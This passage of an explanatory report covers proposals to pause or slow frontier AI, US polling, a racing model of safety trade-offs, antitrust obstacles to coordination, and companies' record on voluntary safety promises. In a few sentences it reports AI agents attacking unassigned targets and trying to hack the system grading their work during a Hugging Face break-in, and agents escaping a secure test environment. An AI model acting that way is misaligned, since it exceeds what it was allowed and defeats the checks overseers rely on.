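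Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, took the idea to Congress in March 2026, when he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on AI data centres. In *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, he objected to letting "a handful of billionaire Big Tech oligarchs" make decisions that would reshape democracy and the economy. A draft bill from his Senate office that month (2026) quotes both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement.

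In August Sanders asked the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause development themselves and reminded them of their companies' past promises to do so (Axios, *Sanders calls for AI development pause*, 2026). On 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the bill would also permanently ban superintelligence and direct the government to seek international agreements against it.

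Under this bill, Congress would impose the pause and a regulator's rules would end it, which settles some of the questions the open letters left open. But the permanent ban goes further than the 2025 statement. Even if most people came to want superintelligence, developers could not build it unless Congress changed the law.

In early December, Sanders declared AI a national emergency in a Senate speech and said he would "rather be safe than sorry" (Giella, 2026, *Bernie Sanders Declares National Emergency Over AI, Demands Ban*). The declaration had no legal force because only the president can declare a national emergency (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency*). Sanders planned to try again in January, when Democrats would control the Senate, though their majority would not guarantee enough votes for a pause.

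### Halting and slowing down

A halt stops development until someone decides to restart it, whereas a slowdown, such as Amodei's proposed waiting period, lets it continue at a lower speed. If the public or its representatives cannot agree, a halt stays in place by default, but under a slowdown the companies keep developing.

Many people inside the companies want at least the ability to slow down. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on inspections, agreements and other tools that would let countries control how fast companies automate AI development. They worried that AI systems doing AI research could improve faster than people could understand or control them. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces most of the statement, which also describes strong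 pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a copy of the list saved that day by a programmer, akrolsmir (2026), has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. According to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026), the total had passed 1,200 by the next day. Amodei signed, and OpenAI endorsed the statement as a company.

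The Decoder pointed out that the signatories asked only for the ability to brake, not for a pause, and that they disagreed about much else. They did not make public consent a condition for continuing development. Their request matters to people who want a halt because the same inspections and agreements could enforce one. Government involvement would also help companies that fear antitrust claims, which several already face for supporting a slowdown.

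Some lawmakers who had chosen disclosure now wanted a slowdown too. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the legislators who led the drafting of the three state AI laws urged the laboratories to coordinate their pace. The legislators thought this was probably the only way to prevent a catastrophe.

| Proposal | What would stop | What would end the halt |
|---|---|---|
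| 2023 letter | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months, to be spent on shared safety rules |
| *Coordinated Pausing* | Work related to a dangerous ability found in tests | Safeguards that meet an agreed standard |
| 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Sanders and Casar's bill | Advanced AI development for a time; superintelligence permanently | A regulator's safety rules, for the temporary pause only |
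| "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet | Not applicable: it asks for tools to slow development |

### What Americans tell pollsters

In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 74% of Americans surveyed had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026) lists the poll's sample and margin of error. Most people also think AI development is moving too quickly, as Labow reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) for AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found strong support for an off switch.

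| Poll | Sample | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac, 24–27 September 2026 | 1,202 US adults; ±3.5 points | Trust in the leaders of AI companies | A lot 3%, some 21%, not so much 29%, none at all 45% |
| Quinnipiac, same poll | Same | What US AI companies should do, from four options | 30% stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated; 47% slow down |
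| AP-NORC, 24–28 September 2026 | 2,140 US adults; ±2.9 points | The speed of AI development in the US | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely US voters | A guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems | 86% want one |

On Quinnipiac's second question, 77% of respondents favored slowing or stopping development, but fewer than a third chose stopping. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly found that Americans wanted to slow development, not stop it.

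Other wording produces much more support for a halt. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults backed an immediate pause until developers proved that advanced AI was safe. Nearly three-quarters also supported slow, heavily regulated development. Those figures add up to well over 100%, so at least a third must have supported both. Quinnipiac made people choose one option, so its poll better shows how many prefer a halt to a slowdown. The institute also campaigns for a ban, which is a reason to give its survey less weight than the independent polls.

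Answers about China vary in the same way. Quinnipiac found that 69% thought it important to stay ahead of China. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Barbara Ortutay and Linley Sanders, 2026) reports that slightly fewer than half in AP-NORC's poll called competing with China "extremely" or "very" important. Neither result shows how many people would accept a halt if China kept developing AI.

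### What a poll can authorise

These polls are good evidence that Americans are not content to let company leaders decide alone, and they give elected politicians a reason to act. But the respondents have no authority to decide for everyone else, and they could support a pause without having to say what they would give up for it or when it should end. All the respondents were American, although the models affect people everywhere.

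Public distrust extends beyond companies to the government. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% said they could trust neither party to handle AI well. In a May survey of 2,064 adults by CBS News (2026), most doubted that the government would ensure AI was used appropriately.

When the Future of Life Institute asked who should determine the development of advanced AI, people ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations above companies, which came fourth. A survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that Americans wanted policy debates to focus 57% on science and 42% on the public's values. Many people apparently want experts to have a large say, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that development may resume only when the public approves.

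Votes have an authority that polls lack. In the November 2026 elections, voters passed 46 of 47 measures restricting data centres, by Giella's count, and Sanders called the result "an unmistakable message". But those voters were deciding about construction, often with electricity bills in mind. A company that one town rejects can also train its model elsewhere.

People voting on a halt would need to know which models it covered, how inspectors would enforce it and what would end it. Congress could put those details into a law, and voters could remove the members who passed it. That would be much stronger consent than a poll, though only from Americans.

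## Does competition make companies release too early?

People who want licensing, a halt or a negotiated slowdown often argue that companies release models before they are ready because they fear a competitor will get there first. If so, a careful company can't solve the problem alone, and someone has to restrain all the companies at once. If not, better management inside each company might be enough.

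Competition makes a company release too early if the same company, with the same model but weaker rivals, would have tested for longer or held the model back. But the company might have launched on the same day anyway because it wanted the revenue or thought the model was good enough, in which case competition didn't cause the early release. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2023 without OpenAI or Google, so the evidence comes from theory, companies' own accounts, and the few cases in which rivalry changed while little else did.

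### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety developers would give up to win a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. A winner with a safety level of 0.4 has a 40% chance of success and a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

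Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. A team with enmity 0 doesn't care who wins, and a team with enmity 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by 0.2. Enmity is 0.5, meaning each team values its own success at 1 and the other's at 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the rival can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.4. The rival would then have almost a 40% chance of success, worth about 0.4 to it. Staying behind is worth only 0.3 to the rival, because the leader has a 60% chance of a success that the rival values at 0.5. The rival would therefore cut its safety, and the leader would have to cut its own to stay ahead.

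The companies stop cutting safety when the leader's level reaches 0.4. To overtake the leader, the rival would have to cut its own safety to 0.2, and overtaking would then be worth 0.2. Staying behind is also worth 0.2 (0.4 × 0.5), so the rival gains nothing by taking the extra risk.

In general, if *s* is the leader's safety, *g* the gap in capability and *e* the enmity, overtaking is worth *s − g* to the rival and staying behind is worth *s(1 − e)*. The two are equal when *s = g/e*. Above that level the rival gains by overtaking, so the most safety the leader can choose while keeping its lead is *g/e*, or 1 if *g/e* is greater than 1.

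| Capability gap | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 0.2 | 0.2 or less | 1 | 0% |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |

Adding teams makes this race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities fall at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is 1, the formulas give an average chance of disaster of 67% with two teams and 83% with five.

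Knowledge can also make the race more dangerous. If neither of two teams knew its own capability or its rival's, the 67% would fall to 50%. Chatbot companies publish their test scores and outsiders rank their models, so they usually have a fair idea of who is close behind. This is a problem for people who want companies to disclose more about their models' capabilities. Disclosing safeguards might have a different effect, but Armstrong and colleagues did not study that.

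The figures rest on strong assumptions. They describe a single race with one winner, in which every team feels the same enmity, each cut in safety adds the same amount of speed, and no customer, court or regulator punishes a careless team. Real chatbot companies launch new models repeatedly, and a company with the second-best model can still sell it, which should weaken the temptation to cut corners. However, a disaster in the assumed race leaves every team with nothing, while a real company would bear only part of the harm, so it might take more risks than these teams do.

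The percentages therefore can't be used to estimate the actual danger. The model is more useful for its prediction that a company with a wide lead will take more care than one with a rival close behind.

### OpenAI's forecasts before GPT-4

Before it launched GPT-4, OpenAI worried that competition could lead companies to lower their safety standards, spread bad norms and develop AI faster. In its report on the model, OpenAI called this danger "acceleration risk" and gave it as one reason for spending six months on safety work.

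The forecasters who predicted that a further six-month delay would ease racing also considered how OpenAI publicized and sold the model. They expected that publicizing it more quietly than GPT-3 would help too. OpenAI doubted that quieter publicity would help much when a model had new abilities that people could easily try, as they had with ChatGPT after its quiet launch.

These forecasts are about how GPT-4 would affect other companies, not how those companies affected GPT-4's release. They are also predictions, and nobody can check what a later launch would have done. They do show that OpenAI launched despite advice that waiting would ease the race. No rival had a public model as good as GPT-4 in March 2023, so under the racing model OpenAI had room to be careful, and the six months it took were long by later standards.

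### From months to days

Reported testing times fell as rivals caught up. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had compressed the final safety tests of GPT-4o, a faster successor to GPT-4, into about a week. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some people testing o3, a model trained to reason through problems, had less than a week, compared with months for GPT-4. Its sources blamed competition. OpenAI said it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them.

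| Model | Released | Reported time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | Six months | Safety research, risk assessment and revision after training |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | About a week | Final safety tests |
| o3 | April 2025 | Less than a week for some testers; three weeks for METR | Testers' access before launch |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 27 days | First public warning about its hacking ability to release |

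The periods in the table cover different things, so they cannot show exactly how much testing shrank. GPT-4 was also a larger step from its predecessor than GPT-4o was. A company that releases a small improvement every few months can reuse its earlier tests, and may do as much testing in a year as one that makes a single large release.

Some faults take time to find, however. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the Financial Times that testers discovered some of its dangerous abilities only two months into testing. But more time does not guarantee success, as Microsoft learned with Bing Chat, and it helps little if leaders launch against their reviewers' advice, as Google's did with Bard.

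Competition may have hastened at least one of these launches. The parents of a teenager who died by suicide alleged in a 2025 lawsuit that Altman moved up GPT-4o's launch to get ahead of Google. OpenAI presented the model on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference, which is consistent with the allegation but does not prove it.

### Launches that come in clusters

Companies now often release models within days of each other. xAI released Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025, Google released Gemini 3 the next day, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November. Altman then declared a "code red" at OpenAI, and the company released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. Google's leaders had used the same phrase about ChatGPT three years earlier. On 5 February 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released new coding models.

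The Verge reported that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.2 later in December but moved it up because of competition. According to The Wall Street Journal, some employees had asked for more time to improve the model. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told reporters that the code red had helped with the release but was not why it came that week. Even if The Verge was right, the release came at most a couple of weeks early, and the employees' request seems to have been about the model's quality rather than its safety.

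The gaps between major versions have shortened too. OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5, and 13 months to go from GPT-5 to GPT-6. This is a rough measure, because companies choose their own version numbers. Development has also become faster. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. A company that finishes models sooner will release them sooner, even if it tests each one as carefully as before.

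### The model Anthropic held back

Companies sometimes hold back a model despite competition. In spring 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which by its account could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic decided not to release it widely. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to a small group of organisations that run critical infrastructure, and committed $100 million to help them strengthen their systems before criminals had similar tools.

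No law required the company to restrict access to Mythos. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* describes the decision as welcome but also a reason for alarm, because the next company might see the same abilities and choose to launch quickly. Within weeks, there were reports that unauthorised users had got into Mythos despite the restriction.

Anthropic gave up sales of Mythos to ordinary customers while competing with OpenAI and Google. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that a company with serious rivals cannot delay a release. It is weaker evidence against the racing model, which predicts that a leader will be careful when its lead is wide. Anthropic had an ability that no rival had publicly matched, so it risked less by waiting than a company in second place would have. Its safety policy reflects similar reasoning. Anthropic's promise to delay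 a model that can automate AI research applies only if the company clearly leads.

Anthropic may have had commercial reasons as well. News that a model is too dangerous to sell is powerful advertising, and a company short of chips might have to limit access anyway. Outsiders cannot tell how much these reasons mattered. By June, Anthropic had begun selling a newer model, Fable 5, to the public, and the US government had stepped in to suspend access to it.

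### The call to slow down together

On 12 September 2026, nine days after OpenAI released Astra, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling on companies to improve their models more slowly. He wrote that commercial incentives could drive "a race to the bottom" and worsen the risks of AI. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. One was AI's growing role in building AI. The other was the break-in at Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system that graded their work. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

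He thought the pause proposed in 2023 had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling powerful ones. By 2026, he argued, an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. His plan had three parts:

1. Each company would give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's. Anthropic committed to this immediately, whatever its rivals did.
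2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of development, with government help where the law made agreement difficult.
3. Democratic governments would try to reach an arrangement with authoritarian ones.

The plan is some of the most direct evidence that competition affects how fast companies move. Anthropic promised to admit evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, but it made limits on speed depend on an agreement with them. One would expect this of a company that would rather go slower but fears being overtaken.

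Supporting a slowdown is also what one would expect of a company that wants to keep its lead, because a slowdown that applied to everyone would make it harder for rivals to catch up. The leading companies gave up nothing by agreeing in public, so their agreement is weaker evidence of their motives than a delayed product would be. Karpf agreed with Amodei about the race to the bottom, and described a few companies racing for market share and investors' cash as "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes." But he doubted that the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters in a row and was telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion.

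### The lawsuit

Six days after the essay, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, which now makes Grok. They filed the case in a federal court in Northern California and want to represent paying subscribers across the country (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that the leaders' exchange on 12 September was an illegal agreement between competitors. They say slower progress gives subscribers less for their money (Fortune, 2026, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*).

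The plaintiffs, like the people who fear a race, believe that competition speeds up AI progress. They say the companies agreed to make progress "slower than competition would otherwise produce", and they count the extra speed as a benefit to customers. But their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between these companies controlled its safety. The plaintiffs do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

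Under American law, the plaintiffs have to show that the companies agreed to slow down, not just that several independently decided to or said they would like to. Amodei had foreseen this problem, and his essay asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman welcomed federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work.

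A company can slow down alone without a waiver. Eight days after the suit, Fortune reported that OpenAI was pausing training for a second time because its agents had again escaped from a secure test environment. A company that pauses falls further behind if its rivals keep going, which is why the companies wanted to coordinate.

### What competitors may agree to

American courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as fixing prices, as illegal without asking whether they did any good. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing how an agreement harms competition against how it helps. A shared method for testing models could pass fairly easily. An agreement to postpone launches is harder to defend because customers would otherwise get the models sooner.

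A 1978 Supreme Court case makes a defence based on safety even harder. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, and argued that low bids would lead to poor and dangerous work. The court held that the society could not justify restricting competition by claiming that competition itself was unsafe. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety would be making a similar claim.

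Lawyers had raised the problem before the suit. In June, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had suggested. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) supported a bill to stop the law from deterring legitimate joint work on security. Lawfare also published proposals for "safe harbors", rules that list the ways companies can cooperate without fear of prosecution.

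Uncertainty about antitrust law may already limit safety testing. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety, but only models that were already public. The International Center for Law & Economics cites an analysis suggesting that antitrust concerns may hold back similar work on unreleased systems. If so, some of the people best able to find a model's faults can examine it only after launch. The companies may also have kept to public models because few firms want to show an unfinished product to their main competitor.

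The request for an antitrust exemption met strong resistance in Washington, although some senators had tried to add one to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). Senator Hawley, who in 2023 had proposed licensing AI companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to agree on limits (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). The Trump administration dismissed the idea as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

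Many competition lawyers also opposed an exemption but thought the companies could do a lot without one. For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts whether agreements to slow the release of new capabilities needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it would challenge a plan they have described. One pointed to "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards" in the name of safety. The Chamber did not name the experts or say how many replied, so the results are an informal sample of professional opinion.

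In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Evan Miller of the law firm V&E similarly argued that companies had more room for joint safety work than the debate suggested. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) went further and called the request for an exemption a ruse.

*Any State Can Make AI Safety Cooperation Legal* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that states can allow AI companies to cooperate on safety. Federal antitrust law generally does not apply to private cooperation that a state clearly authorises and actively supervises. California could in principle let companies agree on minimum testing times, as long as state officials reviewed what they did. A law requiring every company to test for a set period would avoid the antitrust problem, because the companies would not have to agree on anything.

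### Rivalry or ordinary haste

A company without competitors would still have reasons to hurry, because it would have to pay for its chips and staff. Competition and financial pressure usually appear together. While preparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, Anthropic would have had both as reasons not to delay. Its rivals were rushing out their own models, and it was closing an investment round that valued it at more than $60 billion.

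Comparing Google's decisions before and after ChatGPT comes closest to a fair test. Google had not turned LaMDA into a consumer product before ChatGPT appeared, but it released Bard less than four months afterwards. The company and the underlying technology were much the same, but the competition had changed. ChatGPT had also shown Google that millions of people wanted a chatbot and would forgive its mistakes, which might have persuaded even a monopolist to launch one. But a monopolist could have taken another six months to fix the problems its reviewers had found without losing those people to a competitor.

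Anthropic also chose to release Claude only after rivals had made similar abilities public. In both cases, rivalry probably affected whether and when a company released a chatbot. The evidence that it shortened the testing of later models is weaker, because better tests, smaller upgrades and faster development could also explain much of the reduction in testing time.

If the subscribers' lawsuit gets far enough, the companies may have to hand over internal messages about how they set launch dates and what they expected rivals to do. A message showing that a company moved up a launch because of a competitor's plans, while its safety staff were asking for more time, would be much stronger evidence than a pattern of dates.

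## Have companies kept the promises and limits they set themselves?

People who argue for letting developers decide on releases assume that developers will respect their own limits, even when a competitor gives them a reason not to. Since 2023 the leading companies have made many public promises about testing, disclosure and pausing, and researchers have checked a good number of them.

### The White House commitments

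Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* on 21 July 2023. Eight others, including IBM and Nvidia, joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024.

The companies made eight promises. They said they would have staff and outside experts red-team new models, share information about dangers with governments and one another, protect unreleased weights, and reward people who reported flaws. They also said they would develop ways to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on their models' abilities and limits, study risks to society, and use AI to help address problems such as cancer and climate change.

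PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) pointed out that some of these promises called for outside oversight without specifying who would provide it. The companies also promised to protect children and advance privacy, but nobody defined what either would require. They faced no penalty for failing, and the White House set up no body to monitor them. The July version covered only models more powerful than any already released, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best.

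*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) turned the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside red teams. Two researchers separately scored all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The two researchers agreed on 76% of the answers, and the whole team resolved the disagreements.

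The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, Anthropic second with 80% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst at showing that they protected their model weights. The average for that promise is 17% in the paper's summary and 23% in its results, because the software company Palantir gets zero in the text and full marks in the table. The average for red teaming, the promise most relevant to a release decision, was 35%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic documented tests for every danger the White House had listed.

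A low score doesn't prove that a company broke a promise. Apart from promising to publish reports, the signatories had not agreed to disclose what they did to keep their promises, and a company has good reason to keep some security measures secret. High scores can mislead too. The highest average, 92%, was for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half the companies made no such models, and most of those got the points automatically. Meta earned a child-protection point for working with child-safety groups, although encryption on its services prevents it from detecting some abuse. The researchers also had no scores from before July 2023, so they could not tell whether the promises changed what the companies did.

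### Two broader scorecards

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much companies disclose. Its 100 indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power, and what the developer reports about the model's abilities, its risks and how people use it. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score had fallen most of the way back to its 2023 level.

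| Round | Companies | Average score | Highest score | Where the information came from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public sources |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies submitted |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 (IBM) | Company reports for seven; the researchers' own search for six |

The rise in 2024 came largely from a new method: the researchers asked companies for reports, and each company revealed new information on about 17 indicators on average. For 2025 the researchers changed many indicators, asked for more detail about training data, and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so part of the fall may also come from the method. Some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computing power behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

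Meta's score fell by 29 points between those rounds, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5. Of the six companies scored in all three rounds, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported, which makes high test scores hard to trust. A company can earn points for reporting things that have little to do with safety, such as its energy use.

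The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) tries to judge safety itself. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey. Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The lowest grades were for "existential safety", which covers plans to keep much more powerful AI under control. The institute's two-page summary shows no grade above a D+ in that category.

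These grades depend heavily on the reviewers, who each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The institute is also a campaign group, and one reviewer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, signed its 2023 letter. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that the scores do not certify how safely any particular model performs. The grades cover evidence only up to 3 June 2026, so they leave out OpenAI's handling of Astra.

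OpenAI's rank varied widely depending on what was measured. It came first in the White House study, second in the safety index, and fifth among the six companies that the transparency researchers had scored from the start.

### OpenAI's board crisis

A promise is more credible if someone inside the company can enforce it. In 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board seemed well placed to do so because it controlled the company, and most of its members were independent and held no shares.

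On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) said he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. The board also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

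Investors pressed for Altman's return, and Murati supported it. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video service Twitch. According to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an account of the crisis, Shear threatened to resign unless the board gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

Microsoft then offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who wanted to follow them. By Monday, 701 of OpenAI's 778 staff had called on the board to resign, according to one employee's count reproduced by Search Engine Journal. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, joined them. Many employees also had money at stake, because OpenAI had been preparing a sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion.

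Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever and two other directors who had voted against him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board. Adam D'Angelo, the fourth, stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

The board had the power to dismiss Altman, but when it did, the company nearly lost its staff. In testimony played in court in 2026, Murati said OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She had wanted Altman to stay, although she also described him as sometimes deceptive. The directors made their position worse by explaining so little, which gave staff no reason to accept the decision.

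### What the board knew

Toner gave her reasons on a podcast in May 2024. She said Altman had withheld information from the board for years and sometimes lied to it. "We learned about ChatGPT on Twitter," she said (Fortune, 2024). She also said he had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes.

According to PYMNTS, Taylor, by then the board's chairman, replied that an independent review had found the dismissal was not based on concerns about product safety or security. This doesn't contradict Toner's account of what the directors had been told about the launch, because the review's finding concerned their reasons for the dismissal.

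Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose. At the 2026 trial, Toner repeated her account under oath, the Daily Journal reported. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without consulting it. Zilis has children with Musk and works for one of his companies, but her account matches Toner's. OpenAI's executives may not have thought a quiet "research preview" needed the board's attention, but the directors could not have weighed the risks of a release they did not know about. McCauley testified that the nonprofit structure was meant to resist pressure from investors, but The Mendocino Voice (2026) noted that the structure relied on OpenAI's leaders to keep the board informed.

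Another safeguard failed at about the same time. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told The New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without approval from the Deployment Safety Board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this, then confirmed that it had run a small test that the board had not reviewed beforehand.

### What the 2025 restructuring changed

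OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 after the attorneys general of Delaware and California examined its plans. Its business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, kept control (Fortune, 2025) and holds about a quarter of the shares.

The agreement gave the nonprofit some clearer powers over releases. It alone can appoint and remove the company's directors, who are barred from considering shareholders' financial interests in safety and security decisions. Its Safety and Security Committee can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. In 2023 the board's most obvious way to stop a chief executive it distrusted was to dismiss him, but the committee can now block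 a single model without removing anyone.

The weak point in these powers is that the nonprofit and the company began with almost identical boards, so the same people were supposed to run the business and restrain it. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) sets out a partial remedy. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who did not sit on the company's board. OpenAI must also notify the attorney general before making significant changes to its governance.

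OpenAI described the result as the strongest "mission-focused governance in the industry". Critics of the original plan were less positive, but accepted that the two attorneys general had improved it. In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), the campaign Not For Private Gain counted 20 concessions and called the outcome "a substantial improvement", though still contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission.

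A jury found in May 2026 that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and the judge dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). The case therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its founding promise. *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, an analysis from the University of Western Australia, argues that OpenAI's foundation formally controls the company, but that in practice OpenAI is a profit-seeking business with a charitable shareholder.

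### Late reports and missed deadlines

In July 2023 the companies promised to publish a report, with safety tests, on each significant new model the commitments covered. Several companies have since released models before publishing the reports, or without publishing them at all.

| Release | What happened to the report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's deep research, February 2025 | Published about three weeks after launch | It first offered the tool only to its highest-paying subscribers |
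| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, March 2025 | Published about three weeks after the public could use the model | The first release was "experimental" |
| OpenAI's GPT-4.1, April 2025 | None | It was "not a frontier model" |
| xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Published about six weeks after launch | None at launch |

Google's explanation is weak because people could use the experimental version and be harmed by it, just as they could with a finished one. OpenAI's is more reasonable if GPT-4.1 was no more capable than models it had already tested, but outsiders had to take the company's word for that. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had promised at an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish a safety framework. It issued a draft in February 2025 and said it would publish a revised version within three months, but took six.

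OpenAI also failed to keep a promise about research. In July 2023 it said it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing unnamed sources, that the team never received close to that much and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for computing power. OpenAI had just dissolved the team after its two leaders resigned, and said it would spread the work across its other research groups.

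### Changing the rules

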